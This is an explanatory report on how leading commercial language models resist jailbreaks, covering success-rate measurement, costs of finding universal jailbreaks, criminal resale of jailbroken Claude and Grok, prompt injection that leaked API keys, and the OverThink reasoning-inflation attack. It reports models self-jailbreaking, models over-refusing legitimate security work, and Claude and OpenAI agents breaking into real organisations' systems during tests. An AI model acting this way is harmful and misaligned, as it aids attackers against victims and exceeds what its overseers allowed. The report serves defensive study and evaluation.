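Limiting an answer to a general overview leaves it with almost no benefit for a professional whose job is to prove that an attack works. OpenAI acknowledged in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that its safeguards might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

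OpenAI gathers better evidence about p from outside the conversation by vetting security professionals through its Daybreak programme, which gives them access in two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer cybersecurity safeguards. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra training for advanced security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* compares how many higher-risk, dual-use requests each tier's model completed.

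| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference, so nearly all of these refusals must have come from the model's own training. Vetting a user is not enough if the model still responds as it would to an unvetted one. However, the benchmark is a poor guide to routine security work. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that it covers tasks such as bypassing logins and chaining several exploits together. OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* that its general model with trusted access could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work.

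OpenAI has documented safe-completion training in detail only for GPT-5, but it still limits what the public can get from newer models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in September that the public version of GPT-6 Astra would review code for security flaws and help patch them, but would refuse to write a working demonstration of an exploit. OpenAI planned to give more capable access first to a small group of testers and then to defenders through Daybreak. Vetting makes it less likely that a user means harm, but a vetted employee can still turn malicious, and a thief can take over an approved account.

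## Which commercial models have proved vulnerable

Most of the success rates so far come from researchers testing their own attacks, and each group chose its own models, requests and judge, so comparing the figures would not show whether Claude is safer than Gemini. Many of the figures are also out of date. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded on at least 94% of requests to four models from 2025, but newer models have since replaced all four as their companies' best. Other groups have run identical attacks on competing companies' models, which allows a fairer comparison, though these tests can also mislead.

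### What a success rate can hide

Automatic judges have particular trouble with models that reason in writing. Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, checked several judges against human labels on 1,440 answers. A search for stock refusal phrases did worst, and about four in ten of the answers it marked as harmful were safe. Yang blames the chain of thought, which often discusses law and ethics in the same words as a refusal. Single language models used as judges also varied widely in accuracy. When Yang counted an answer as harmful only if three models agreed, almost none of the counted answers were safe. But this rule misses any harmful answer that even one of the three models overlooks.

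Grading errors can also favour one company's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below its own o3 and o4-mini on a set of known jailbreaks. After reading the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the gap. The Claude models often declined by redirecting the user to something lawful, and the grader sometimes mistook these refusals for compliance.

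The choice of attacks can also change the ranking. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, found that DeepSeek's models partly resisted software-optimised attacks but were more susceptible to hand-written ones, while GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent. Most tests also ignore how much computing an attack needs. *Risk Under Pressure* points out that one attack can need orders of magnitude more than another. If two attacks each succeed half the time within 100 tries, these tests rate them as equally dangerous, even if only a wealthy attacker could afford the second.

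MLCommons, an industry consortium, tests each model with and without jailbreaks, using the same judges both times, to account for harmful answers the model would have given anyway. Its *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* calls the drop in the share of safe answers a resilience gap. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports an average gap of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text-to-text models, 35 of which received a lower safety grade under attack. The gap is useful only alongside the two rates behind it, because a model whose share of safe answers drops from 60% to 50% has a smaller gap than one that drops from 99% to 80%, but is less safe in both conditions.

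Tests also differ in how much of a service they cover. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of their outer safeguards for the 2025 exchange, so those results mostly describe the models themselves. Outside testers usually test the whole service. In the FAR.AI report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe sending plain harmful requests to Claude Fable 5. The service blocked every request before the model could answer, so the test did not measure whether the model itself would refuse.

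### One attack on 23 models

In 2026 an independent researcher tried one universal jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies. Each model received the same 179 requests about weapons and hacking, once in plain form and once with the attack. Where the service allowed it, the researcher ran the test twice, first with reasoning off or at its minimum and then with reasoning set to high. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers from 0 to 1, and only a 1 counted as a success.

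| Model | Attack success rate, reasoning off | Attack success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 96% | no improvement |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hacking requests only | 90% | 66% |
| Grok 4.5 | almost none | almost none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

Reasoning helped most of the models, and the Kimi traces suggest why. At least 86% of Kimi K3's traces explicitly described the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. Kimi K2.5 was less reliable. In the 42 cases where it still complied, its reasoning was about two and a half times as long and included justifications for helping, such as that the information was already public.

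Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to accept the attack immediately, then used its extra reasoning to make the harmful answer more detailed. With Gemini 3 and 3.1, reasoning lowered the attack's success rate, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 19 of the 29 hacking requests. Hacking was a weak point for other companies' models too. Across all runs, the attack worked on 47% of hacking requests and 37% of the rest.

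Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 questions when the researcher asked them directly, but none under attack. It described nearly all of those 15 as well-documented public knowledge. The collection seems to include questions that Anthropic is willing to let its model answer, and the attack may have made them look more suspicious than they were.

Resisting one attack in a single test doesn't prove that a model is secure. The researcher began telling companies about this attack in September 2025, so some may have blocked it without fixing the underlying weakness. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to break that autumn. Later Grok models resisted well, and Grok 4.5 gave only one partly harmful answer. But FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the easiest to break of the four flagships it compared in July 2026. The highest rates are easier to interpret, because a single successful attack is enough to show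 a weakness. All the DeepSeek models in the test failed almost completely, as did Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick.

### Why thinking helps in some tests and hurts in others

Yang's main result, by contrast, was that the four attacks tested on nine models almost always had higher success rates when the models were thinking. The cleanest evidence comes from Alibaba's small Qwen3 models, because users can turn thinking on and off in the same model. On HarmBench, the success rates of three of the attacks against the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 13.0% to 26.0%, from 11.5% to 17.5% and from 2.0% to 7.5% when thinking was turned on.

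The fourth attack showed a larger rise, but its rates on Yang's two collections of requests differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points for all four sizes of Qwen3. That looks like a copying error, so the other three attacks are better evidence.

Yang's largest differences in attack success involve distilled DeepSeek models. These models can't turn thinking off, so Yang compared them with ordinary chat models from the same families. One attack succeeded 39.0% of the time on the distilled model based on Llama and 0.2% of the time on its chat counterpart. That difference includes the effects of everything that changed in training, and Yong and Bach showed that training on harmless reasoning problems can badly weaken refusals.

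The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic produced mixed evidence on whether reasoning protects models from jailbreaks. Both companies' reasoning models resisted known jailbreaks clearly better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In another test, each model acted as a mathematics tutor who had to guide students without giving them the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off resisted the students' excuses far better than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on, because longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to conclude that an excuse is reasonable. Every model rejected some of the silliest excuses, but most gave in to plausible ones that claimed some authority.

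Models sometimes failed even when their reasoning was sound. In one of OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 identified a trick to make it reveal a password and concluded that it should not reveal it, but then printed the password in its answer. In Anthropic's half of the exchange, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, o3 did well, but o4-mini, also a reasoning model, was willing to cooperate with misuse, as were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

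Extra thinking may strengthen whatever habits a model learned in training, which would reconcile these results. Kimi K3 used it to recognise an attack. The models in Yang's study often noted that a request was harmful, then decided that answering would serve "educational purposes", which is self-jailbreaking. Yang also reversed the effect by making the reasoning start with a safety check, which cut one attack's success rate on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 26.0% to 0.6%. The model was still thinking, so the content of its reasoning must have mattered more than the fact that it reasoned.

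A commercial model may appear safer with reasoning on because a separate system monitors the reasoning and blocks the request. With reasoning on, Gemini 3.5 Flash often gave very short replies, which the researcher who ran the 23-model test took as a possible sign of such a monitor. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 blocked every request with reasoning on. The Kimi results are stronger evidence that reasoning itself makes a model safer, because the traces show the model recognising the attack.

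### What it costs to break a model

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison is broader and estimates what an attacker would have to spend. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak techniques and used software to combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester then built another 500 by hand. The team ran all 1,500 against four flagship models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

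The attacks that passed trials on small samples of requests were then tested on 72 requests in the domain, half of them detailed technical questions and half openly harmful ones. Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72, or 54 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
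|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Expertise helped greatly against the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert mostly succeeded in the same domains as the random search, so experience helped more with exploiting known weaknesses than with finding new ones.

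Two weeks earlier, the team had also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI were not limited to a single release. xAI's Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 only in biology, one of the five domains, where the number of universal jailbreaks the expert found fell from ten to zero.

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 figure by dividing the total cost of attacking Grok 4.5 by the number of universal jailbreaks they found, which implies a total of about $3,650. Many of those jailbreaks may be variations on the same idea. A second estimate, corrected for such duplicates, is $102 to $206 for Grok in the domains where it was vulnerable, and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

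The two methods also give different results for where Grok is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as the cheapest domain, at $24. The correction for duplicates makes cyber the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain, but the full report records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. With either method, an attacker would need tools like FAR.AI's to get these prices, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

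None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. One likely reason is that all four services filter this subject heavily, blocking at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model answered. Gemini's service, by contrast, blocked none of the plain cyber requests. The judge may also have affected the result, because it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, and a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, and the test could never count it as universal. The misses can't have been perfectly even, because the testers found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but the biology results probably make the models look more resistant than they are.

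The judge is less likely to have missed successful jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it recorded none. Human reviewers read 200 answers that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, older models from the same companies, had given under attack, and in the end found no successful jailbreaks.

### What finding nothing proves

Suppose that a tester tries 1,000 random attacks and none of them works. The true share of working attacks could be zero, or the tester could have been unlucky. If one attack in 100 worked, 1,000 failures in a row would almost never happen. If one in 1,000 worked, it would happen about 37% of the time. For a working share p and N tries, the chance of finding nothing is

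$$(1-p)^N$$

which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. After 1,000 failures, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about three attacks in 1,000 work. An attacker drawing from the same collection would need at least 333 tries on average. At $10 a try, that comes to $3,330.

A tester who had stopped after 100 failures could claim a minimum of only 33 tries, or $330, for the same model. This minimum depends partly on how many attempts the tester made, so it is not an estimate of the true cost, which could be far higher, or infinite if no attack in the collection works.

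FAR.AI's corrected estimate follows the same logic. In simplified notation,

$$\text{cost} = c \times n \times \frac{N}{W} \times r$$

Here c is the price of one request to the model, n is the average number of requests spent on each candidate attack, and N is the number of candidates. W is roughly the number of candidates that prove universal, with doubtful ones counting for less, and r corrects for duplicates. When no candidate works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, for the reason given in the toy example.

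Their standard for confirming that an attack is universal takes 103 requests. An attacker who applied it to every candidate would need about 34,000 requests for each success, so a limit of $14,200 implies a price of about 41 cents per request. But Timm and colleagues also consider a thriftier attacker, who drops weak candidates after eight requests. For this attacker,

$$n = 8 + 95s$$

where s is the share of candidates that pass the short trial. Against a model that resists nearly everything, s is close to zero, so n is about 8. At the same price per request, the limit falls to about $1,100. The report nevertheless gives $14,200 for both attackers, which would be right only if nearly every candidate passed the trial. It also gives that same limit for all four models in biology, although a request need not cost the same on each.

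This correction does not change the order of the four models. A minimum of $1,100 is still five to eleven times the comparable figures for Grok 4.5, and two to four times those for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evidence is much weaker for the gap of more than a hundredfold that FAR.AI's announcement emphasises.

Even if the limit is correct, it applies to the average attacker. If three attacks in 1,000 worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 tries. The limit also covers only attacks like those in the collection. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's answers, which they acknowledge can be especially effective against the most robust models.

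### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its experts can change their approach when something fails, so their results complement FAR.AI's. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that the time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's attack team, gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours.

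The improvement was uneven. In one comparison, Davies reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Companies seem to have concentrated on the subjects that worried them most, which fits the biology results in FAR.AI's test. More capable models did not resist jailbreaks much better, and differences in general capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the progress to engineering effort.

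The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's experts had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. A few weeks later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any domain for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest public model. The results are compatible because FAR.AI used fixed attacks, and an attack need not work on most requests to obtain hacking advice.

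At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, six hours of such an expert's time would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,000. Few people have the skills of AISI's team, so most attackers would need longer or would fail, unless an expert shared a universal jailbreak with them.

### Was Claude Fable 5 broken?

A cybersecurity jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to restrict access to the model in June 2026, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic had released Fable on 9 June. Three days later, the government barred people who were not US citizens from using it or its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The newsletter reports that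 Anthropic has since addressed the jailbreak.

The government's response shows that officials took the jailbreak seriously, but not that it was universal. A jailbreak that works on only a few requests can still be serious if those requests are dangerous enough. The word "broken" suggests that an attacker could get help with most harmful requests, which such a narrow jailbreak would not allow.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) also tested Fable, but on a much wider range of subjects. It used four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The study appeared on 15 June, while Fable was offline, so its tests must have used the version from before the repair. Three models rejudged each apparent success by majority vote. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks, and simple disguises almost never worked. Most of the successful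 attacks adapted to the model's answers.

Franco's results agree well with FAR.AI's. FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks and found that none of them worked on Fable 5. Franco found that fixed disguises rarely worked but adaptive attacks sometimes did. Fable 5 was therefore very hard to break with known tricks, but a persistent attacker could still get some harmful answers. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the repair, so its result can't show whether the June version had a universal jailbreak, and no public test has confirmed one.

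### The models on sale in December 2026

F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of the security company F5, publishes a monthly security ranking that covers more models than FAR.AI's comparison. In July, the latest flagships had fairly similar capabilities, but their security scores ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. The August edition, *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (F5 Labs, 2026), added Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which matches FAR.AI's order. F5 sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection, but that interest gives it no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over xAI.

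A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh. In a few months, xAI either greatly improved its safeguards or became much better at stopping the kinds of attack that F5 uses. Grok 4.5 resisted the jailbreak in the 23-model test but failed against many others, which is a reason to wait for a second test of Grok 4.7. But buyers who still judge Grok by its July results may be relying on outdated evidence.

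No independent group appears to have published a jailbreak comparison that includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Meta's Muse Wonder. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra covered only biology. Results for earlier models do not reliably predict how newer ones will perform, as the decline in GPT-6.2 Astra's jailbreak resistance showed.

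## Risks to businesses and users

Jailbreak tests count harmful answers but don't measure the harm that results from them. In real use, those answers can harm a criminal's victims, the person using the model or a firm that has built a product around it, and any of these harms can lead to a legal claim. Many of the documented cases of harm involve no known jailbreak, so better resistance to jailbreaks would have prevented only some of them.

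### Misuse against other people

One person turned jailbroken Claude models into a commercial hacking tool called AI Pentest Checker. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, traces the tool to a Russian-speaking seller known as Trim, who posted a jailbreaking tutorial on a criminal forum in March 2026 and returned with a finished product on 21 June. Maor dates the tutorial to 13 March, while Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives 31 March. Trim claimed to have paid an unofficial reseller $4 for access to Claude.

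The tool looks for security flaws in websites. Fourteen conventional scanning programs that need no AI do much of the work. Claude Opus 4.8 handles the most serious flaws, and GLM-5, another company's model, writes the report. Claude therefore seems to supply the judgement that would otherwise come from a skilled person. Trim advertised a complete report in under ten minutes.

Nearly all of this comes from the seller's own posts, and sellers exaggerate. Maor names no victims, and neither account gives the number of customers or shows how well the tool works. Trim's tutorial recommended other models for when Claude refused, so the jailbreaks evidently failed at least sometimes.

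Another seller besides Trim is Kriminal, a subscription chatbot service. Todd reported in August 2026, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. The service markets itself to criminals, yet it appears in Google's search results and has a public price list. Its customers need no skill at jailbreaking because the access they buy is already jailbroken.

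Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them show how much Claude's contribution varied.

| Operation | What Claude added | What remains uncertain or failed |
|---|---|---|
| One activist hacking European political groups | Helped write an attack program and a search engine for stolen personal data | The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, but nobody knows how many would have been possible without AI |
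| Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Did nearly all the work in a theft of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours | How much of the group's total haul depended on AI |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Wrote guidance software for a rocket | A test firing apparently failed, and Anthropic has no evidence of a working weapon |
| A scientist planning risky bird flu research | Mostly clerical help with data and study design, from Anthropic's weakest models | Anthropic does not assert that the scientist meant harm |
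| A French advertising agency running about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Few real readers appear to have engaged with them |

Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they can't show how common misuse is. It also has an interest in appearing vigilant, and outsiders can't check most of the details. Its most believable conclusion is that the hackers relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software, and that AI mainly reduced the labour. The reduction can still matter a great deal to victims, because an attack that needs fewer people is worth trying on smaller targets.

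Anthropic does not describe most of these cases as jailbreaks. Some users hid their purpose, and others asked for things that looked harmless. A Russian buyer of military goods, for example, mostly wanted help finding suppliers and requesting price quotes. Refusals limited some of the damage. Claude would not help a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic accuse real people of being militants, though the operator then attributed the story to anonymous sources. One company's safeguards are also less effective when a capable alternative has weaker ones. A platform serving virus researchers sent the questions that Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model.

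Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560 accounts, had used AI to write malware. This figure covers only the people Anthropic caught, and those it missed may behave differently. Attackers also misuse AI tools other than Claude. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analyses prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines, which were running tools from several AI companies.

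Some models help with harmful requests without any jailbreak. In a 2026 pilot, a counter-terrorism group sent plain harmful requests to 27 models, and about a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave real help towards an attack. That rate is a poor guide to the leading commercial services, because 23 of the models were open-weight, including two whose safety training had been deliberately removed.

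A model can harm outsiders even when nobody is trying to misuse it. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that Claude broke into three real organisations during Anthropic's security tests. In one case, malware that a model had uploaded ran on 15 systems. Anthropic called the incidents a containment failure, since the tests were supposed to have no internet access. Training Claude to resist jailbreaks would not have prevented that access.

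### Harm to the person using the model

A jailbreak can also harm users who had no part in it. Many people reach a model through an app or reseller, which can alter their questions before passing them on. The user sees only the original, innocent question and the reply, with no sign of the change.

The independent researcher who ran the 23-model test used altered messages on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, while posing as a user in distress. The model encouraged self-harm and continued after the invented user hesitated.

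Users would find the attack hard to detect, and the model can't recover the original question from an altered one. An output classifier is more likely to catch the attack, because the harmful reply still has to pass through it. The developer could also notice the same suspicious alteration in many customers' messages, if it keeps records and the intermediary doesn't vary the text.

Anthropic describes a group that sold customers cheap access to Claude but secretly sent their questions to another model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic advises customers to buy access only through authorised channels. This protects them from this kind of fraud, but an app with legitimate access to a model could still alter their prompts.

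### Stolen keys and hostile content

A firm that builds on a model usually connects to it with a key, a secret code that identifies the account to charge, so a stolen key can cost the firm money. In a prompt injection attack that Anthropic investigated, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read. The system followed them and disclosed its credentials, including keys for several AI providers. The criminal then used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never gained access to it.

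A thief can sell stolen keys or use them to run further attacks at the owner's expense. Those attacks also appear to come from the owner, who may have to explain them to the provider. The suspected ShinyHunters members used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Firms can also leak keys without being attacked, as some developers did by publicly posting session records that contained encrypted reasoning. In either case, the firm has to replace the keys and work out what a thief could have accessed with the old ones.

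### Paying for unnecessary reasoning

An attacker can cost a firm money by making its model reason for longer, even when customers still get correct answers. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted time-consuming problems in material that models read while answering questions. The models worked through these problems in their chains of thought, then answered the users as usual. Because the problems were harmless, the models had no safety reason to refuse them. Developers often hide the chain of thought, so users would have little reason to suspect an attack.

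The researchers measured the effect on two collections of factual questions, FreshQA and SQuAD.

| Model and questions | Reasoning tokens per question, before and after | Increase | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, FreshQA | 570 → 7,150 | 13-fold | 91% → 95% |
| o1, SQuAD | 160 → 7,440 | 46-fold | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5, FreshQA | 560 → 3,610 | 6-fold | 84% → 80% |
| GPT-5, SQuAD | 150 → 2,940 | 20-fold | 100% → 99% |
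| Claude 3.7, FreshQA | 340 → 1,710 | 5-fold | 78% → 83% |

o1 generated about 7,300 extra tokens per question on SQuAD and 6,600 on FreshQA, so the two attacks would have cost a firm roughly the same. The increase on SQuAD was proportionally larger, at 46-fold, mainly because SQuAD questions normally need so little reasoning.

The attack also worked on coding agents, multiplying reasoning by up to 4.3 in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 in Claude Code and 12.7 in OpenCode, an open-source agent running Kimi K2.6. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17-fold, which its main results do not support.) These figures understate the cost for some agents, which also wrote extra files while solving the planted problem. Claude Code's output, for example, roughly quadrupled. All the finished programs still passed their tests, so ordinary quality checks would have missed the attack.

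Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but their own results are mixed. Under attack on FreshQA, GPT-5 generated 3,610 reasoning tokens, more than the 2,180 from the older o3-mini. On SQuAD, GPT-5 generated fewer, at 2,940 against 4,900. The higher prices of newer models are a more certain problem. Claude Fable 5 generated about 3,900 reasoning tokens per question under attack, which would cost 19.5 cents at its price of $50 per million tokens.

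Suppose that a firm's assistant answers N questions a day and that a fraction f of them lead it to a page with a planted problem. If each affected question adds Δ reasoning tokens at a price of p per token, the extra daily cost is

$$\text{extra cost} = N \times f \times \Delta \times p$$

A firm that handles 100,000 questions a day would pay an extra $152.50 a day, or about $4,600 a month, if the attack affected 5% of them. This assumes a price of $10 per million tokens and 3,050 extra tokens per affected question, the increase for GPT-5 on FreshQA. The firm's normal reasoning bill would be $560 a day, so the attack adds 27%. That is a nuisance for a large company and could be serious for a small one that charges its customers a flat fee. The attacker gets none of the money, so the attack may appeal only to vandals and unscrupulous competitors.

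Delay may matter more than cost. The study reports tokens rather than seconds, but at 100 tokens a second, the extra 3,050 tokens would take about 30 seconds. Many customers would give up before then, and long answers can also hold up other people's requests.

This attack is hard to defend against because the planted text contains nothing forbidden. None of the three commercial and open-source safety filters in the study flagged it. The researchers also had another model remove irrelevant text before the main model read it. When the planted text was tailored to its surroundings, this step returned reasoning to its normal length but cut accuracy from 60% to 30%. With generic planted text, reasoning stayed about six times as long as normal and accuracy fell to zero.

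Paraphrasing the material worked better. It kept reasoning between half and one and a half times its normal length, and accuracy was 40% to 50%. But the test was probably very small, since every accuracy figure is a multiple of ten and the model scored higher when attacked without any defence (100%) than when not attacked (60%).

Kumar and colleagues propose two other defences that they did not test. A monitor could look for unrelated problems in the chain of thought, or the service could set a reasoning limit based only on the user's question, since an attacker could use the retrieved material to make a simple question look difficult.

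### Legal exposure

The main new laws on safeguards apply to the companies that develop powerful models, rather than to every business that uses one. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that can withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. But the code sets no maximum attack success rate, so one successful jailbreak would not prove that a developer had broken its commitments.

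US state laws focus on extreme harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A jailbreak that helps with ordinary fraud falls far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also covers safety plans and incident reports.

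Most of the prominent claims against OpenAI in 2026 do not depend on a jailbreak. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued in October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. These are alleged failures in ordinary use. California sued in November over OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test, without an outside attacker. The courts have not yet decided whether the safeguards were legally inadequate.

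The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could bear on jailbreaks. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that exaggerates its model's resistance to attack may face legal as well as technical risk. The same would apply to a smaller firm that advertises its assistant as impossible to jailbreak.

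Firms that deploy models also remain subject to older law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That customer had asked an honest question. A firm would probably have a better defence against someone who deliberately tricked its assistant into promising a refund, but that defence would be little use against other customers whose data the assistant had leaked. Under EU data protection law, a firm generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, whether or not a jailbreak caused it.

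### What a deploying firm controls

A firm that rents a model can't retrain it, but it can limit what the model can access. Permissions are the most dependable control because they still work when a jailbreak or planted instruction succeeds. An agent that summarises web pages doesn't need to read a file of passwords, and if it can't read the file, no planted instruction can make it send the contents to a stranger. Anthropic recommends protecting AI keys as carefully as any other credentials for live systems. The firm can also require a person to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as payments.

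Separating untrusted text from instructions also helps, but labels alone are weak protection because models infer a passage's role largely from its style. It is safer to have one model without access to tools read outside material and pass on only specific items, such as a date or a price. A second model, which can use tools, receives those items but never the original page. This works best for narrow tasks. An assistant interpreting a long contract needs most of the text, and a strict filter may remove something important, as happened in the OverThink experiments.

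A firm can use logs to find out what went wrong. They should record which outside material the model read, which tools it used and how many reasoning tokens it wrote. The token count is useful even when the provider hides the reasoning. If a type of question normally takes about 560 tokens and suddenly takes 3,600, someone should look at the page the model was reading. The logs need protection because they can contain customers' private information.

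Spending limits cap the damage. In the earlier example, a limit of 2,000 reasoning tokens per question would reduce the extra daily cost from $152.50 to at most $72. It would also cut off some difficult but legitimate questions, and the firm may have to pay for unfinished answers. A single daily limit for the whole service is riskier because an attacker who uses it up shuts down the service for everyone. Separate limits for each customer and each key avoid this.

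A fallback model keeps the service running when the main one is unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 was for more than two weeks in June 2026. The firm should use the fallback only for outages and test it against the same attacks as the main model. Using it to get around refusals would repeat what the virus researchers' platform did deliberately. Resistance varied widely between companies' flagship models in FAR.AI's July comparison, so an emergency switch to another provider could remove most of the firm's protection.

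## Classifiers and monitors that block attacks

When an attack gets past a model's own training, a safety classifier or chain-of-thought monitor can still stop it. These separate models can catch what the main model misses because the main model must both help the user and decide whether it should, and those jobs sometimes conflict. In refusal dilution, a harmful request arrives when the model is well into a harmless task. In self-jailbreaking, the model is already inclined to help and finds a reason to do so. Developers train a classifier only to score text, so it has no task to finish and no earlier reasoning to continue. It also doesn't have to follow the user's instructions. If a user writes that the rules are suspended today, the classifier can treat that claim as a sign of an attack.

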